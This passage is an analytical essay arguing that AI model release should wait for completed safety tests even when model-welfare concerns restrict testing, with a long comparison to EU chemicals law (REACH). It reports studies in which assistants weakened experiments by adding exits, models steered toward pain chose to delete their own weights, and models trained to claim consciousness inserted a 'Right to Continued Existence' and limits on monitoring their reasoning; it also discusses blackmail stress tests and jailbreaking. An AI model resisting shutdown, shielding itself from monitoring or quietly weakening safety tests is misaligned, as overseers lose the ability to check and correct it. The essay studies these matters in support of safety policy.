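# Making AI release depend on completed safety evaluations, even where welfare limits the testing

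## The rule and the gap it is meant to close

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before releasing them to the public. Some philosophers, and at least one large developer, also think that an AI model might be or become a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. If they are right, some safety tests could wrong the model, and a developer might decide not to run them. A release condition is a rule that nobody may release a product until specified evaluations are complete. Under such a rule, a developer that skipped a required test to protect the model could not release it.

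A company might have a finished model and one test left on its safety plan. The testers plan to convince the model that an engineer will erase it that night, give it access to the engineer's private email, and see whether it tries blackmail. A member of staff objects that this would be cruel if the model can suffer. Management agrees, drops the test, and puts the model on sale the following Monday. Nobody has lied, and the objection may be sincere, but the public now has a model whose behavior under that kind of pressure is unknown. The objection gave the company a reason to skip the test, but no reason to release the model.

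### What the tests are for, and why they might do harm

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves under pressure, or whether its safeguards hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes company safety frameworks built on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the developer adds security measures, controls on use and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Under its framework, Meta does not release a model that it rates as high-risk. Test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, but these commitments cannot take effect if nobody runs the evaluations that trigger them.

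Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe searches for deception, for ways around the model's safeguards and for uses such as fraud. Red teams do miss things, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges, but one good attack can provide as much evidence as a lot of gentler testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a test by how far its result should shift the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 prompts or half that often. If it gives no harmful answers on a fixed list of 520 prompts, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Now suppose a skilled attack would succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time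 in ten against a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Kaur chose the success rates for illustration, but they suggest that the harsh tests most open to a welfare objection may also be the most informative.

The argument that such tests could harm a model begins with deception. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers disguise the test. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this with Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. To meet safety rules that require red-teaming, her makers trick her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and they erase her memory when she chooses badly. They also induce stress and fear in her until she stops thinking unwanted thoughts.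 Bradley and Saad argue that this would be grossly wrong if done to a human, and that Emma's mind is similar enough to a human's for the same judgment to apply. Today's language models are much less like humans than Emma is, so the evidence about them is weaker. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that merely rejecting answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. They leave open whether the model feels anything. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft's AI division, by contrast, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer."

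Jhaveri and colleagues also recommend that testers put models through setbacks on purpose, which a welfare limit might well forbid. (A welfare limit is a restriction on how an AI model may be treated or tested, adopted for the model's own sake.) Most evaluations use a fresh copy of the model, with no history of failure, so they will miss any cheating that frustration causes. On this view, the distress is part of what the test has to measure, and testers can't find out whether frustration makes a model cheat if they spare it the setbacks.

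### Whether any developer has done this

No developer is publicly known to have used model welfare as a reason to skip a required evaluation. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that companies could cite model welfare to resist audits, but they call such moves "structural possibilities, not descriptions of current practice."

The few existing examples point the other way. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behavior toward the company's models, in force since November 12. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, the notice expressly exempts "model testing and research." *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges that its experiments might harm the model being studied. It discusses dropping the unpleasant conditions or stopping altogether, but justifies going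 ahead on the grounds that the knowledge could protect many future systems. Neither example involves a safety test that a developer was obliged to run, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with a launch date approaching.

The same result can also come about less obviously, because AI models now help to build experiments on other AI models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these assistants sometimes refuse, or add protections for the model under study, because of how the experiment would treat it. When the request concerned emotional instability and gave no motive for the research, about half of the protections that Anthropic's Claude added came with no explicit welfare reason. A developer that relies on such assistants could therefore end up with a weaker test, or none, without any person having raised welfare as a reason.

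### Four combinations

A model is either tested or untested, and either released or withheld. That makes four combinations, and the two rules forbid different ones.

| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Welfare limit forbids | Welfare limit forbids |
| Untested | Release condition forbids | Neither rule forbids |

A welfare limit that bans the stress test rules out the top row, where the test is run, but still allows the developer to sell the model, as the company in the imaginary case did. A release condition rules out only the bottom-left cell, where the model is released without the test. A developer may still choose not to run the test, but it cannot release the model until it has the result. The same idea appears in the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, as "no data, no market."

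A developer can therefore obey both rules by not running the test and not releasing the model. The rules would contradict each other only if a third rule required release, and none does, although developers face commercial pressure to release. Withholding the model has drawbacks, including for people who would have benefited from it. But these drawbacks follow from taking the welfare limit seriously, and it is better to accept them openly than to pass the risk to the public.

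A release condition, as defined here, requires only that the evaluation be complete. Whether a developer may release a model that did badly is a matter for its safety framework or the law. The example below assumes that a failed test blocks release.

### When pleading welfare pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing the model is worth $100 million to the developer. The test costs $2 million, and the model has a 20% chance of failing it. If release is blocked for any reason, the developer forgoes the $100 million and loses another $30 million on broken contracts and idle staff.

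If the developer runs the $2 million test, it has an 80% chance of earning $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $30 million, for an expected gain of $72 million after the cost of the test. If it skips the test on welfare grounds and can still release the model, it earns the full $100 million. Citing welfare therefore gains it $28 million, even if it cares nothing for the model. If release depends on completing the test, skipping it blocks the launch and costs the developer $30 million, which is $102 million worse than the expected result of testing.

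The next table varies the chance of failure and keeps the other numbers fixed. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the model fails | Run the test | Plead welfare, release open | Plead welfare, release conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5 | 100 | −30 |
| 20% | 72 | 100 | −30 |
| 50% | 33 | 100 | −30 |

If a developer can cite welfare to skip a test and still release the model, its gain from doing so is the cost of the test plus the chance of failure times $130 million (the value of release plus the loss from a blocked release). That gain rises from $8.5 million at a 5% chance of failure to $67 million at 50%, so the exemption would most attract developers whose models are most likely to fail. If release requires a completed test, citing welfare beats testing only when the chance of failure is above about 98% on these numbers, and the model then stays off the market anyway.

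In practice, a bad result often leads to extra safeguards and a later launch, not the permanent block the example assumes. If failing the test costs only $15 million in delay and repairs, the plea is still worth $5 million to the developer when release doesn't depend on the test. The example also ignores damages. A developer that expects to pay for the harm done by a faulty model has its own reason to test. At a 20% chance of failure, the plea stops being profitable once the expected bill for releasing a faulty model passes $140 million. Liability could therefore in principle replace a release condition, but only for harms that courts can trace to the developer and that the developer can afford to pay for.

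The release condition also helps outsiders judge whether a developer's welfare objection to a test is sincere. If developers can release a model without the test, sincere and cynical ones say and do the same things, and a regulator cannot tell them apart. If release depends on the test, only a developer that would pay more than $102 million to spare its model will refuse on welfare grounds. This is hard on a developer with sincere but weaker scruples, which will run a test it thinks is wrong. The condition protects the public but does not help the model, and it will put pressure on the welfare limit if that limit is only a voluntary policy.

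A welfare objection could give managers cover for avoiding an unwelcome test, even if they sincerely believe the objection. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that companies which evaluate their own models have commercial reasons to deploy them. Hard tests can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a single unpublished software flaw, of the sort needed for a demanding cybersecurity evaluation, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. People are also good at avoiding information they don't want. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants divide money with a stranger and use uncertainty about the consequences as cover for selfish choices, while still appearing fair.

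### Four ways around a required test

Laws that make release wait for testing usually allow some exceptions, and a welfare exemption could take any of several forms.

A waiver is permission to skip a required test permanently. A regulator might tell the company in the opening example that it need not run the blackmail test, and the company could then sell the model without ever learning what the test would have shown.

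A deferral is permission to carry out the test later, usually after release. For example, the company may sell the model now if it runs the blackmail test within six months. Until then the public uses an untested model, and the developer has little reason to hurry because its revenue is secure. Deferral makes even less sense for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a developer cannot recall such a model after release.

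Substitute evidence is accepted in place of the standard test. For example, the company might submit blackmail results from a smaller, simpler version of the model that nobody thinks can suffer. Of the four exceptions, only this one is meant to answer the original question by other means, so its value depends on whether it does. Kaur's measure applies here too. If safe and unsafe models would do equally well on the substitute, a good result is no evidence that the model is safe.

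A missed-deadline default is the legal rule for what happens to a product if its evaluation or review is not finished in time. Suppose an agency has 60 days to review a company's test results, and the company may release the model on day 61 if the agency has not responded. A dispute about whether the blackmail test is cruel could easily last longer than that. The model would then reach the public untested, even though no official had agreed to exempt it. If the law instead keeps the model off the market until the agency decides, the dispute delays the launch, which gives the company a reason to help settle it.

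## Welfare limits on how AI models may be treated and tested

Anthropic, a large AI developer, makes the Claude models. Since November 12, 2026, its *Usage Policy* (2026) has banned customers from engaging in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models." The wording of this welfare limit matters to anyone who tests the models.

### What the cruelty ban covers

Anthropic's October announcement made an exception to the cruelty rule for "model testing and research," but the policy itself does not. Other sections of the policy do include exceptions: the one on hacking allows security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test, and the one on surveillance allows authorized security research and journalism. The cruelty rule is a single line at the end of a list that also covers bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. A tester therefore has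 to rely on the word "needless" in that line and on an announcement that is not part of the policy.

Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude should not usually prevent safety tests. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) reports that the company means the ban for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose." A safety test has a purpose, but Anthropic may not be able to see it. If a university group tested whether Claude starts cheating after three hours of insults and rejected answers, its messages would look just like an abusive customer's, and Anthropic would have to decide which it was dealing with. The policy allows Anthropic to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off users it suspects of breaking the rules. The usual penalty is likely to be milder, since the company relies mainly on Claude's ability to end conversations with persistently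 abusive users, but ending the conversation would still spoil a test that depends on sustained pressure.

Another rule in the same policy is a bigger obstacle to outside red-teaming. It bars users from instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, for example by jailbreaking it (tricking it past its safeguards), without Anthropic's prior authorization. The policy doesn't link this rule to the model's welfare. Because of the rule, many outsiders who want to run harsh tests already need permission, and they could ask for an assurance about the cruelty rule when they request it.

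The policy applies to "users," meaning anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services, such as people using the apps, businesses building on the models and customers of cloud providers. It does not mention Anthropic's own staff testing a model that is not yet a product, and on the most natural reading it does not apply to them. If so, the ban gives Anthropic no reason to skip an evaluation before release, and the company can still run something like the blackmail test in the opening example. A company that wanted to protect its models during internal testing too would have to write a new rule, which might well limit the tests on which release depends.

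The scope of such a rule depends on whom it is meant to protect. SmarterArticles lists three candidates: the model; the person typing, whose habits might get worse; and everyone else, including people that person later talks to. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes the model's moral status as "deeply uncertain" but serious enough to call for caution, so protecting the model is probably at least part of the aim. An automated test in which no person types anything cruel would not be a concern if the rule were meant only to protect human character, but if it is meant to protect the model, such a test is as bad as a manual one and perhaps worse, because a program can repeat it thousands of times.

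### The "AI torture chamber"

Anthropic announced the ban during a public dispute over cruelty to AI models. In late September 2026, a user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published a project called the AI Torture Chamber. It lets people talk to small, freely downloadable models while a signal pushes the models toward language about pain. Critics demanded that GitHub take it down, and some reportedly sent its creator death threats (Salvaggio, 2026, *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*). Others found the argument ridiculous (Koebler, 2026, *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*).

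The technique came from *The Pain Axis*, a paper that Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had released two weeks earlier. They gave models sentences about painful events, such as a knife slicing into a finger, each ending with the words "I feel:". Just before the model answered, they recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers. They did the same for sentences about anger, threats, bad news and painless bodily sensations, then subtracted one set of recordings from the other. The difference is the pain axis. The more of it the researchers added to a model's internal activity, the more the model wrote about worthlessness and failure.

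SmarterArticles reports that researchers extracted a pain direction from 25 models. When they strengthened this direction, models chose to delete files, including their own weights, far more often than unaltered models did. An equally strong push toward fear did not lead to the same choices.

None of this establishes that a model can suffer, and the researchers write that they have not shown that anything is conscious of the pain axis. Salvaggio compares the work to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified Claude's internal activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude began answering as if it were the bridge, but nobody concluded that it was. Salvaggio also points out that the models in the pain study wrote down the label of the button they chose rather than pressing it. The labels described what each button would do. In the first version of the paper, the researchers argued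 that models would harm users to relieve simulated pain. They later removed that claim, but headlines repeating it are still online.

Salvaggio's comparison is a good answer to people who think the paper found suffering, but it is less convincing as an answer to a safety team, which has reason to care if a model starts choosing to delete files, whatever the model feels. To study this, the team would use much the same method as the torture chamber, so a ban on the method would also stop the research. An exception for research would depend on what people say they are doing. In its own description, for example, the torture chamber is an effort to steer models into strong negative and positive states and measure what they say and do.

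Tagliabue and Dung had faced the same problem in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, where they defended experiments that might harm the model on the grounds that the knowledge could protect later systems. Berg condemned the torture chamber as "gratuitously cruel." These judgments are consistent if an experiment's purpose and likely benefit can justify the distress it might cause. But someone then has to check the purpose and benefit, and a developer about to launch a product is poorly placed to do so for its own experiments.

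There is no public evidence that the dispute led to Anthropic's ban. The company updates its policy every year, and its announcement did not mention the torture chamber, though news coverage soon linked the two. The ban would not have applied to the project anyway, because the experiments ran only on other developers' models, whose weights anyone can download. GitHub told *The Independent* that it had not removed the project, and the newspaper reported that GitHub had added a content warning.

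### When the testing assistant protects the model

AI models that help to build a test can also introduce welfare limits into it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, which researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program published on November 5, 2026, examined how Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 treat other models. The researchers use "welfare regard" to mean a tendency to consider, for another being's sake, whether one's behavior could help or hurt that being, which may have a welfare of its own. They looked for signs of it in seven settings, including some where a model ran experiments on another model and one where a model dealt with an assistant that expressed distress.

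*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard for welfare on average, followed by Kimi K3, but came first in only three of the seven settings. Opus was also the most likely to build protections into its experiments on other models, such as a tool that lets the model under study leave. An exit of this kind was the most common protection in experiments that involved impossible tasks.

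Giving a model an exit from a test can change what the test measures. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model cheats after a long series of failures. In this invented example, the developer runs the test 1,000 times, and the model would cheat in 100 of those runs if it had to keep going. The assistant that writes the test adds an exit, and the model leaves 700 runs early. These include 80 of the 100 that would have ended in cheating, because the model is most likely to quit when it is most frustrated. The developer sees 20 cases of cheating and reports a rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. Leaving out the abandoned runs doesn't solve the problem, since 20 cases in the remaining 300 runs is only about 7%.

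The 2% figure may be right if customers will use a version of the model with the same exit; otherwise, the test has missed four-fifths of the cheating. The developer has still finished its evaluation, so a release condition that requires only a finished test would allow the model's release. For the condition to be of much use here, it has to specify what the test must contain, and someone has to compare the test the assistant built with the one in the plan.

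A reviewer who makes that comparison should usually be able to find the changes. The researchers saw no covert attempts to undermine the experiments. The assistants added protections more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason. A safety team that states its purpose can therefore expect fewer additions than a welfare team, but may still get some.

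Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own families, which is a concern for a developer that uses its current model to help test the next one. Opus also showed more regard when the other model was larger or expressed more distress. If it does the same when helping to build safety tests, it will add the most protections to harsh tests of large models, where a weakened test could do the most damage. Having another company's model build the test, or at least check it, would be a sensible precaution.

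The study measures only apparent regard. An assistant that adds an exit may be copying what it has read about good research practice and have no concern for the other model. But the effect on the cheating rate is the same either way.

### Whether anyone can measure a model's welfare

People disagree about whether developers should ever limit tests for a model's sake. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) argue that there is a moderately strong conflict between AI safety and AI welfare. Safety work can involve deceiving models, watching them, altering them and shutting them down, which would raise serious ethical questions if done to humans or other animals. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both aims and preparing ways to handle the remaining conflicts. A release condition could be one of those ways, because it prevents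 the developer from selling the untested model while people still disagree about whether a test is wrong.

Suleyman flatly denies that AIs feel anything, so he would see no conflict between welfare and testing. If he is right, the model cannot mind being deceived in the blackmail test, and a welfare limit would restrict testing without benefiting the model. Developers that agree with him have no welfare reason to skip a test, so they should have no welfare objection to making release depend on it.

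Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether an AI could have experiences that matter morally. They argue that nobody can measure such experiences, because people can change both the model and the standard it is measured against. Researchers who study animals already have some choice of standard. Many fish do not count as able to suffer if the standard is whether their brains resemble the human circuitry for pain, but they often do if it is whether painkillers reduce the changes in behavior that follow an injury. A developer can also retrain a model so that it passes or fails, which nobody can do with a fish.

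A small amount of retraining can shift a model's preferences. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chua and colleagues (2026) trained a leading model on about 600 question-and-answer pairs asserting that it was conscious. The model's preferences then shifted on 20 matters the training had not mentioned, including shutdown, the privacy of its thoughts, its moral status and lasting memory. A single standing instruction had similar effects without retraining. When the researchers let the model edit a proposal on AI transparency, it added clauses limiting surveillance of models' written reasoning. It also added a "Right to Continued Existence" to terms of service.

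This is a serious problem for any exemption that relies on a model's self-reports. In the earlier example, a welfare plea was worth $28 million to a developer that could still release its model. Producing the supporting evidence with six hundred training examples would take little effort by comparison. The editing result also suggests that when a model claims to be conscious, its statements alone should not determine how anyone may monitor or test it.

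The experiment by Xiao and colleagues can't show that models have no welfare, because it changed what a model said without revealing whether the model was right before or after. A developer could just as easily train a model to deny that anything bothers it, and the denial would be no better evidence than the complaint. People who favor caution mostly argue from uncertainty about what models feel, and this result gives them more reason to be uncertain.

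The objection also holds that a mistaken welfare measure never comes to light. When Michigan's unemployment agency used an algorithm to detect fraud, it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and a class-action lawsuit forced changes. If a welfare test wrongly finds that a model is content, no one sues and nothing visibly goes wrong. Xiao and colleagues argue that using several measures together would not help much, because training can make all of them agree. They conclude that regulators should neither make a model's release depend on welfare scores nor accept its welfare as a reason to resist an audit. As a precedent, they cite proposed American laws that would have required people who recorded cruelty to farm animals to report it quickly, supposedly so that the authorities could step in. Critics said the laws would prevent investigators from gathering the long record needed to prove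 a pattern of abuse.

Xiao and colleagues oppose welfare gates, but their position is compatible with a release condition, which depends on a safety evaluation and not on a welfare score. Their rule on audits is stricter. They would not let a developer refuse an audit on welfare grounds, while a release condition allows the refusal as long as the model is not released. The difference matters most once a model is on sale. If auditors then ask for a new stress test and the developer objects on welfare grounds, a release condition comes too late unless it also requires the developer to withdraw the model.

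Jhaveri and colleagues, in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give a reason to measure states like frustration even if nobody ever learns whether models feel them. Their frustrated model was more likely to break rules. Outsiders can observe rule-breaking, so this provides part of the check that Xiao and colleagues say is missing. If a supposed measure of frustration did not help predict the model's behavior, researchers would have grounds to drop it.

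Xiao and colleagues answer arguments of this kind by saying that bad behavior shows the consequences of a design choice, and that the developer could retrain the model to behave differently. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the rule-breaking as proof of suffering, but Jhaveri and colleagues do not make that claim. For a safety team, it is enough that the model being tested cheats when it is frustrated, so research on welfare-like states can support harsher as well as gentler testing.

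Because models are easy to retrain, making release depend on the test also creates a risk for the models. Suppose a company's rules forbid tests that cause signs of distress. If the company could release a model without the test, it would gain from signs of distress, which would excuse it from testing. If release requires the test, the company gains when the model shows no distress, because the test can then go ahead. It might therefore train the model to stop showing distress without changing whatever caused the signs, if anything did. The safety test would be completed, but people concerned about the model's welfare would have lost their best warning.

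### Whether users would be any kinder than testers

A developer that thinks a model is too vulnerable for a harsh test has to explain why it is willing to release that model to the public. Some customers will insult it, threaten it with deletion and try for hours to trick it. If a few thousand test conversations are too cruel, the argument goes, then so is releasing the model into many more of them. To be consistent, the developer would have to either run the test or keep the model off the market.

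The strength of this argument depends partly on the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the test consists of 2,000 harsh conversations and the released model has 10 million conversations a day.

| Share of users' conversations that are as harsh as the test | Harsh conversations per day | Days until users match the test | Harsh conversations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 365,000 |
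| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 36,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 200 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 2,000 | 365 |

If at least one in about 1.8 million conversations is as harsh as the test, users put the model through more of this treatment within a year than the testers did. The real share is surely higher for some tests. Customers constantly reject a model's answers, and in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments, rejecting answers was enough to raise the signs of frustration. SmarterArticles reports that before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also found a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content.

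Skipping the test could even leave the model worse off. The test puts the model through 2,000 harsh conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 is harsh after release, and the developer learns enough from the test to prevent a tenth of those, the model avoids 3,650 harsh conversations in the first year. Tagliabue and Dung gave a similar justification for their experiments, except that here the same model could benefit.

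The argument is much weaker when the test is harsher than anything users do. The blackmail test puts the model in an invented scenario with an engineer, a mailbox and a deadline for its own erasure, and few customers would build anything so elaborate. Suppose each test conversation is 50 times as bad for the model as a conversation with an abusive customer. The 2,000 test conversations then do as much harm as 100,000 abusive ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is abusive, users would need about two years and nine months to do that much harm, and the developer may have retired the model by then.

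Some tests, such as turning up the pain axis, require access to a model's internal activity, which customers who use the model over the internet don't have. A developer could therefore refuse to run that experiment and still offer the model as an online service without contradicting itself. Publishing the weights would be inconsistent, because anyone could then run the experiment at home, as the creator of the torture chamber did. Xiao and colleagues cite Lermen's (2025) argument that publishing weights is itself morally risky if models have welfare, since every copy is another being that might suffer. A developer that accepted this argument could hardly skip a test for the sake of the model's welfare and then publish the weights.

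A developer might also reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a company may refuse to deceive its model even though it knows that strangers will. Bradley and Saad's complaint on behalf of Emma, the imaginary emulated human, was that her own makers deceived and frightened her. The reply has some force, but less than it would if the company were a bystander, because the company sells those strangers access to the model.

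The hardest reply to answer is that release might be good for the model overall. Most conversations with users are not abusive, and if a model can suffer, perhaps it can also enjoy being useful or talking about something interesting. A stress test is unlikely to offer much of that enjoyment. Parents send their children to school knowing that other children may bully them, but they would not let a researcher bully them to see what happens. A developer that thought of its model this way could sincerely and consistently refuse the test and still want to release the model. The main remaining objection would be that the model could endanger other people, because nobody had tested how it behaves under pressure.

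## REACH: no chemical sold without safety data, animals tested only as a last resort

Since 2007, the European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has barred companies from selling an industrial chemical until they have registered it with safety data. Much of that data has traditionally come from tests on rats, rabbits and fish, but REACH also requires companies to avoid such tests where they can.

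Article 5 of the regulation, headed "No data, no market," prohibits companies from making or selling a substance in the EU without registering it where registration is required, generally from one tonne a year. Article 25 allows tests on vertebrates "only as a last resort." The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) receives the registrations and checks some of them.

The debate over animal testing is simpler than the one over AI models because hardly anyone doubts that animals can suffer. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) refers to animals as sentient beings. It reports that over 15 million animals were used in regulatory testing in the EU between 2015 and 2023. Almost 40% of them, or about six million, were used to assess the safety of chemicals, a category that includes pesticides and chemical medicines as well as the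 industrial chemicals under REACH.

Articles 5 and 25 don't conflict, because a company can't leave out safety information to spare animals. Article 13 lets companies supply the information without the standard tests if they meet the conditions in Annex XI, but cruelty is not one of the grounds listed there. A company that objects to a rat study has to answer the same question another way, show that one of a few narrow exceptions applies, or not sell the chemical in quantities that require the study. The welfare limit therefore mostly leads to substitute evidence, and how well the law works depends on the quality of that evidence.

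### How a company registers a chemical

The data a company must provide depend on how much of the chemical it makes or imports each year. The table gives examples of the data required in each tonnage tier, with the number of substances in ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023). A company must also meet the requirements of any tiers above its own in the table.

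| Tonnes per year | Annex | Examples of required data | Substances, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Skin and eye irritation, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae | 4,901 |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | 28-day toxicity in rats, short-term harm to fish | 2,857 |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day toxicity in rats, harm to the fetus | 2,346 |
| Over 1,000 | X | Harm to the fetus in a second species, effects on fertility and offspring | 2,335 |

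Tonnage is a crude guide to danger. Five tonnes of a chemical in household sprays may reach far more people than 900 tonnes that never leave a sealed plant. But a company knows its tonnage before testing, so the rule is easy to apply.

Before registering, the company must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the same substance. If a study on vertebrates exists, the company may not repeat it and must instead share it and pay part of the cost. Companies that sell the same substance normally submit most of their data together. These rules spare animals without losing any information, so neither side of the argument has much reason to object.

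The company then submits its dossier, and ECHA has three weeks to check that it contains all the required information and that the company has paid the fee. Article 20 expressly excludes any assessment of whether the data or the company's arguments are adequate. If ECHA raises no objection within the three weeks, the company may start making or importing the chemical, even if ECHA hasn't finished the check. This rule does less harm than it might, because a finished check would not have covered the quality of the data either.

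A company needs permission before it starts the more demanding tests in Annexes IX and X. It must first submit a testing proposal, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, which covers the version of REACH that Britain kept after leaving the EU. In the EU, ECHA examines these proposals under Article 40. If a proposal involves vertebrates, ECHA publishes it and gives outsiders 45 days to send in scientific information that might make the test unnecessary. ECHA can then approve, change or reject the test.

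A dossier can count as complete with a testing proposal in place of a test result. The company may therefore sell the chemical while ECHA considers the proposal and a laboratory carries out the test, which can take years. This deferral exists largely to protect animals, since it stops companies from killing them for data that somebody already has. Meanwhile, workers and customers may be exposed to a chemical whose long-term effects nobody has tested. The company must adopt interim safety measures, such as gloves or better ventilation, before it knows what the test will find.

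The last step is the compliance check, in which Article 41 allows ECHA to open any dossier and decide whether it meets the legal requirements, including whether the company had good grounds for leaving out a standard test. For many dossiers, this is the first time anyone outside the companies has to judge the quality of the data. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. A 2020 amendment raised the minimum to 20%, with a deadline of 2023 for dossiers above 100 tonnes and 2027 for the rest.

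### Permitted ways around a standard test

Under REACH, an adaptation is a departure from the standard tests. Some adaptations apply to only one test, and Annex XI sets out the general ones.

A company may rely on existing data, such as an old animal study that did not follow modern laboratory standards. It must show that the study measured the main things the standard test would measure, lasted about as long or longer, and was adequately documented. The company may also use data on people, such as the health records of factory workers exposed to the chemical, if the researchers measured exposure properly and followed the workers for long enough.

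Weight of evidence means combining several independent sources when none would be enough alone. A short rat study, tests on liver cells and a survey of factory workers might together support the conclusion that a chemical does not damage the liver. The company must explain why the combined evidence supports that conclusion. If all three sources cover only a few weeks of exposure, combining them won't show what happens after several months.

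Computer models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships) predict a chemical's effects from its structure. The company must show that the model is scientifically valid, that it covers this type of chemical, and that the prediction is good enough to classify the chemical or assess its risks. For example, a model built from data on simple alcohols may be useless for a compound with many fluorine atoms.

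Read-across uses test results from one chemical to predict the effects of a similar one. The two may share a chemical group that causes the effect, break down into the same products in the body, or belong to a family whose toxicity changes in a regular way as the molecules get longer. The company must show that the similarity is relevant to the effect being predicted. The original study must also cover the main measurements of the test it replaces and last about as long.

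Exposure-based waiving lets a company skip certain longer tests when hardly anyone will come into contact with the chemical. The company must show that exposure stays well below a safe level in every use, that it keeps the chemical under strictly controlled conditions from production to disposal, or that the chemical is permanently locked inside a product. It must document these conditions for the chemical's whole life cycle. Annex XI separately lets companies skip tests that are technically impossible, for instance because the chemical is too unstable.

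Unlike the other routes, an exposure-based exemption is a true waiver, since the company never learns what the test would have shown. It is still defensible, because a hazardous chemical does no harm if nobody is exposed to it. But if exposure changes, such as when a customer starts putting a formerly sealed-in chemical into floor polish, the reason for skipping the test no longer applies and the company has to revise its dossier.

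In all these cases, the company chooses the adaptation, writes the justification and starts selling. ECHA judges the adaptation only if it later selects the dossier for a compliance check. It then sends the company a draft decision for comment and consults the national authorities. If the authorities propose changes, a committee of member states has to agree unanimously, and if it cannot, the European Commission decides. The company can appeal ECHA's final decision to the agency's Board of Appeal, and the appeal suspends the decision until the Board rules.

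### What happens when ECHA rejects a read-across

This example is invented but follows the legal procedure. In 2018 a company registers a solvent for sale at 300 tonnes a year. Registration requires a 90-day study, which normally uses at least 80 rats. The company already has such a study for a related solvent whose molecule is two carbon atoms shorter. It argues that the body quickly turns both solvents into the same acid, so their effects should be the same. ECHA finds the dossier complete, and the solvent goes on sale.

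In 2022 ECHA selects the dossier for a compliance check. Its scientists find no measurements of how quickly the body breaks down the longer molecule. A 28-day study of the company's solvent also found enlarged livers in rats, while the 90-day study of the related solvent did not, so the two may behave differently in the body. ECHA rejects the read-across at the end of 2023 and gives the company two years to run the 90-day study.

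The company appeals, which suspends the deadline. The Board of Appeal upholds the decision in early 2025. In early 2027 the company delivers the study, which killed the rats that the read-across was meant to save. By then the company has sold about 2,700 tonnes of the solvent over nine years without adequate data on how three months of exposure affects the body, and nothing in the procedure has taken it off the market.

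The company could also have submitted an adaptation, meaning a better argument in place of the test. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in *Germany v Esso Raffinage*, that a company told to supply a study may respond this way, and that ECHA must assess the adaptation. This is fair to companies and may spare animals, but it can add another round of review. If the company does nothing, ECHA informs the national authorities, which can impose penalties under their own laws. They could argue that a chemical with an inadequate dossier is not properly registered and should come off the market, since Article 5 requires registration "in accordance with the relevant provisions", but ECHA cannot make them do so.

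Weak read-across arguments were especially common in the early years. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* reports that up to 2015, ECHA rejected or queried many of them for insufficient justification, such as not explaining the biological mechanism. ECHA then published the framework its scientists use to assess these arguments. Companies began using it as a guide, and both their arguments and the acceptance rate improved. ECHA's summary of its 2020 findings, *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for REACH*, still criticized poor documentation, uncertainty about which substance a study had tested, and weak source studies.

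### How often companies use substitutes

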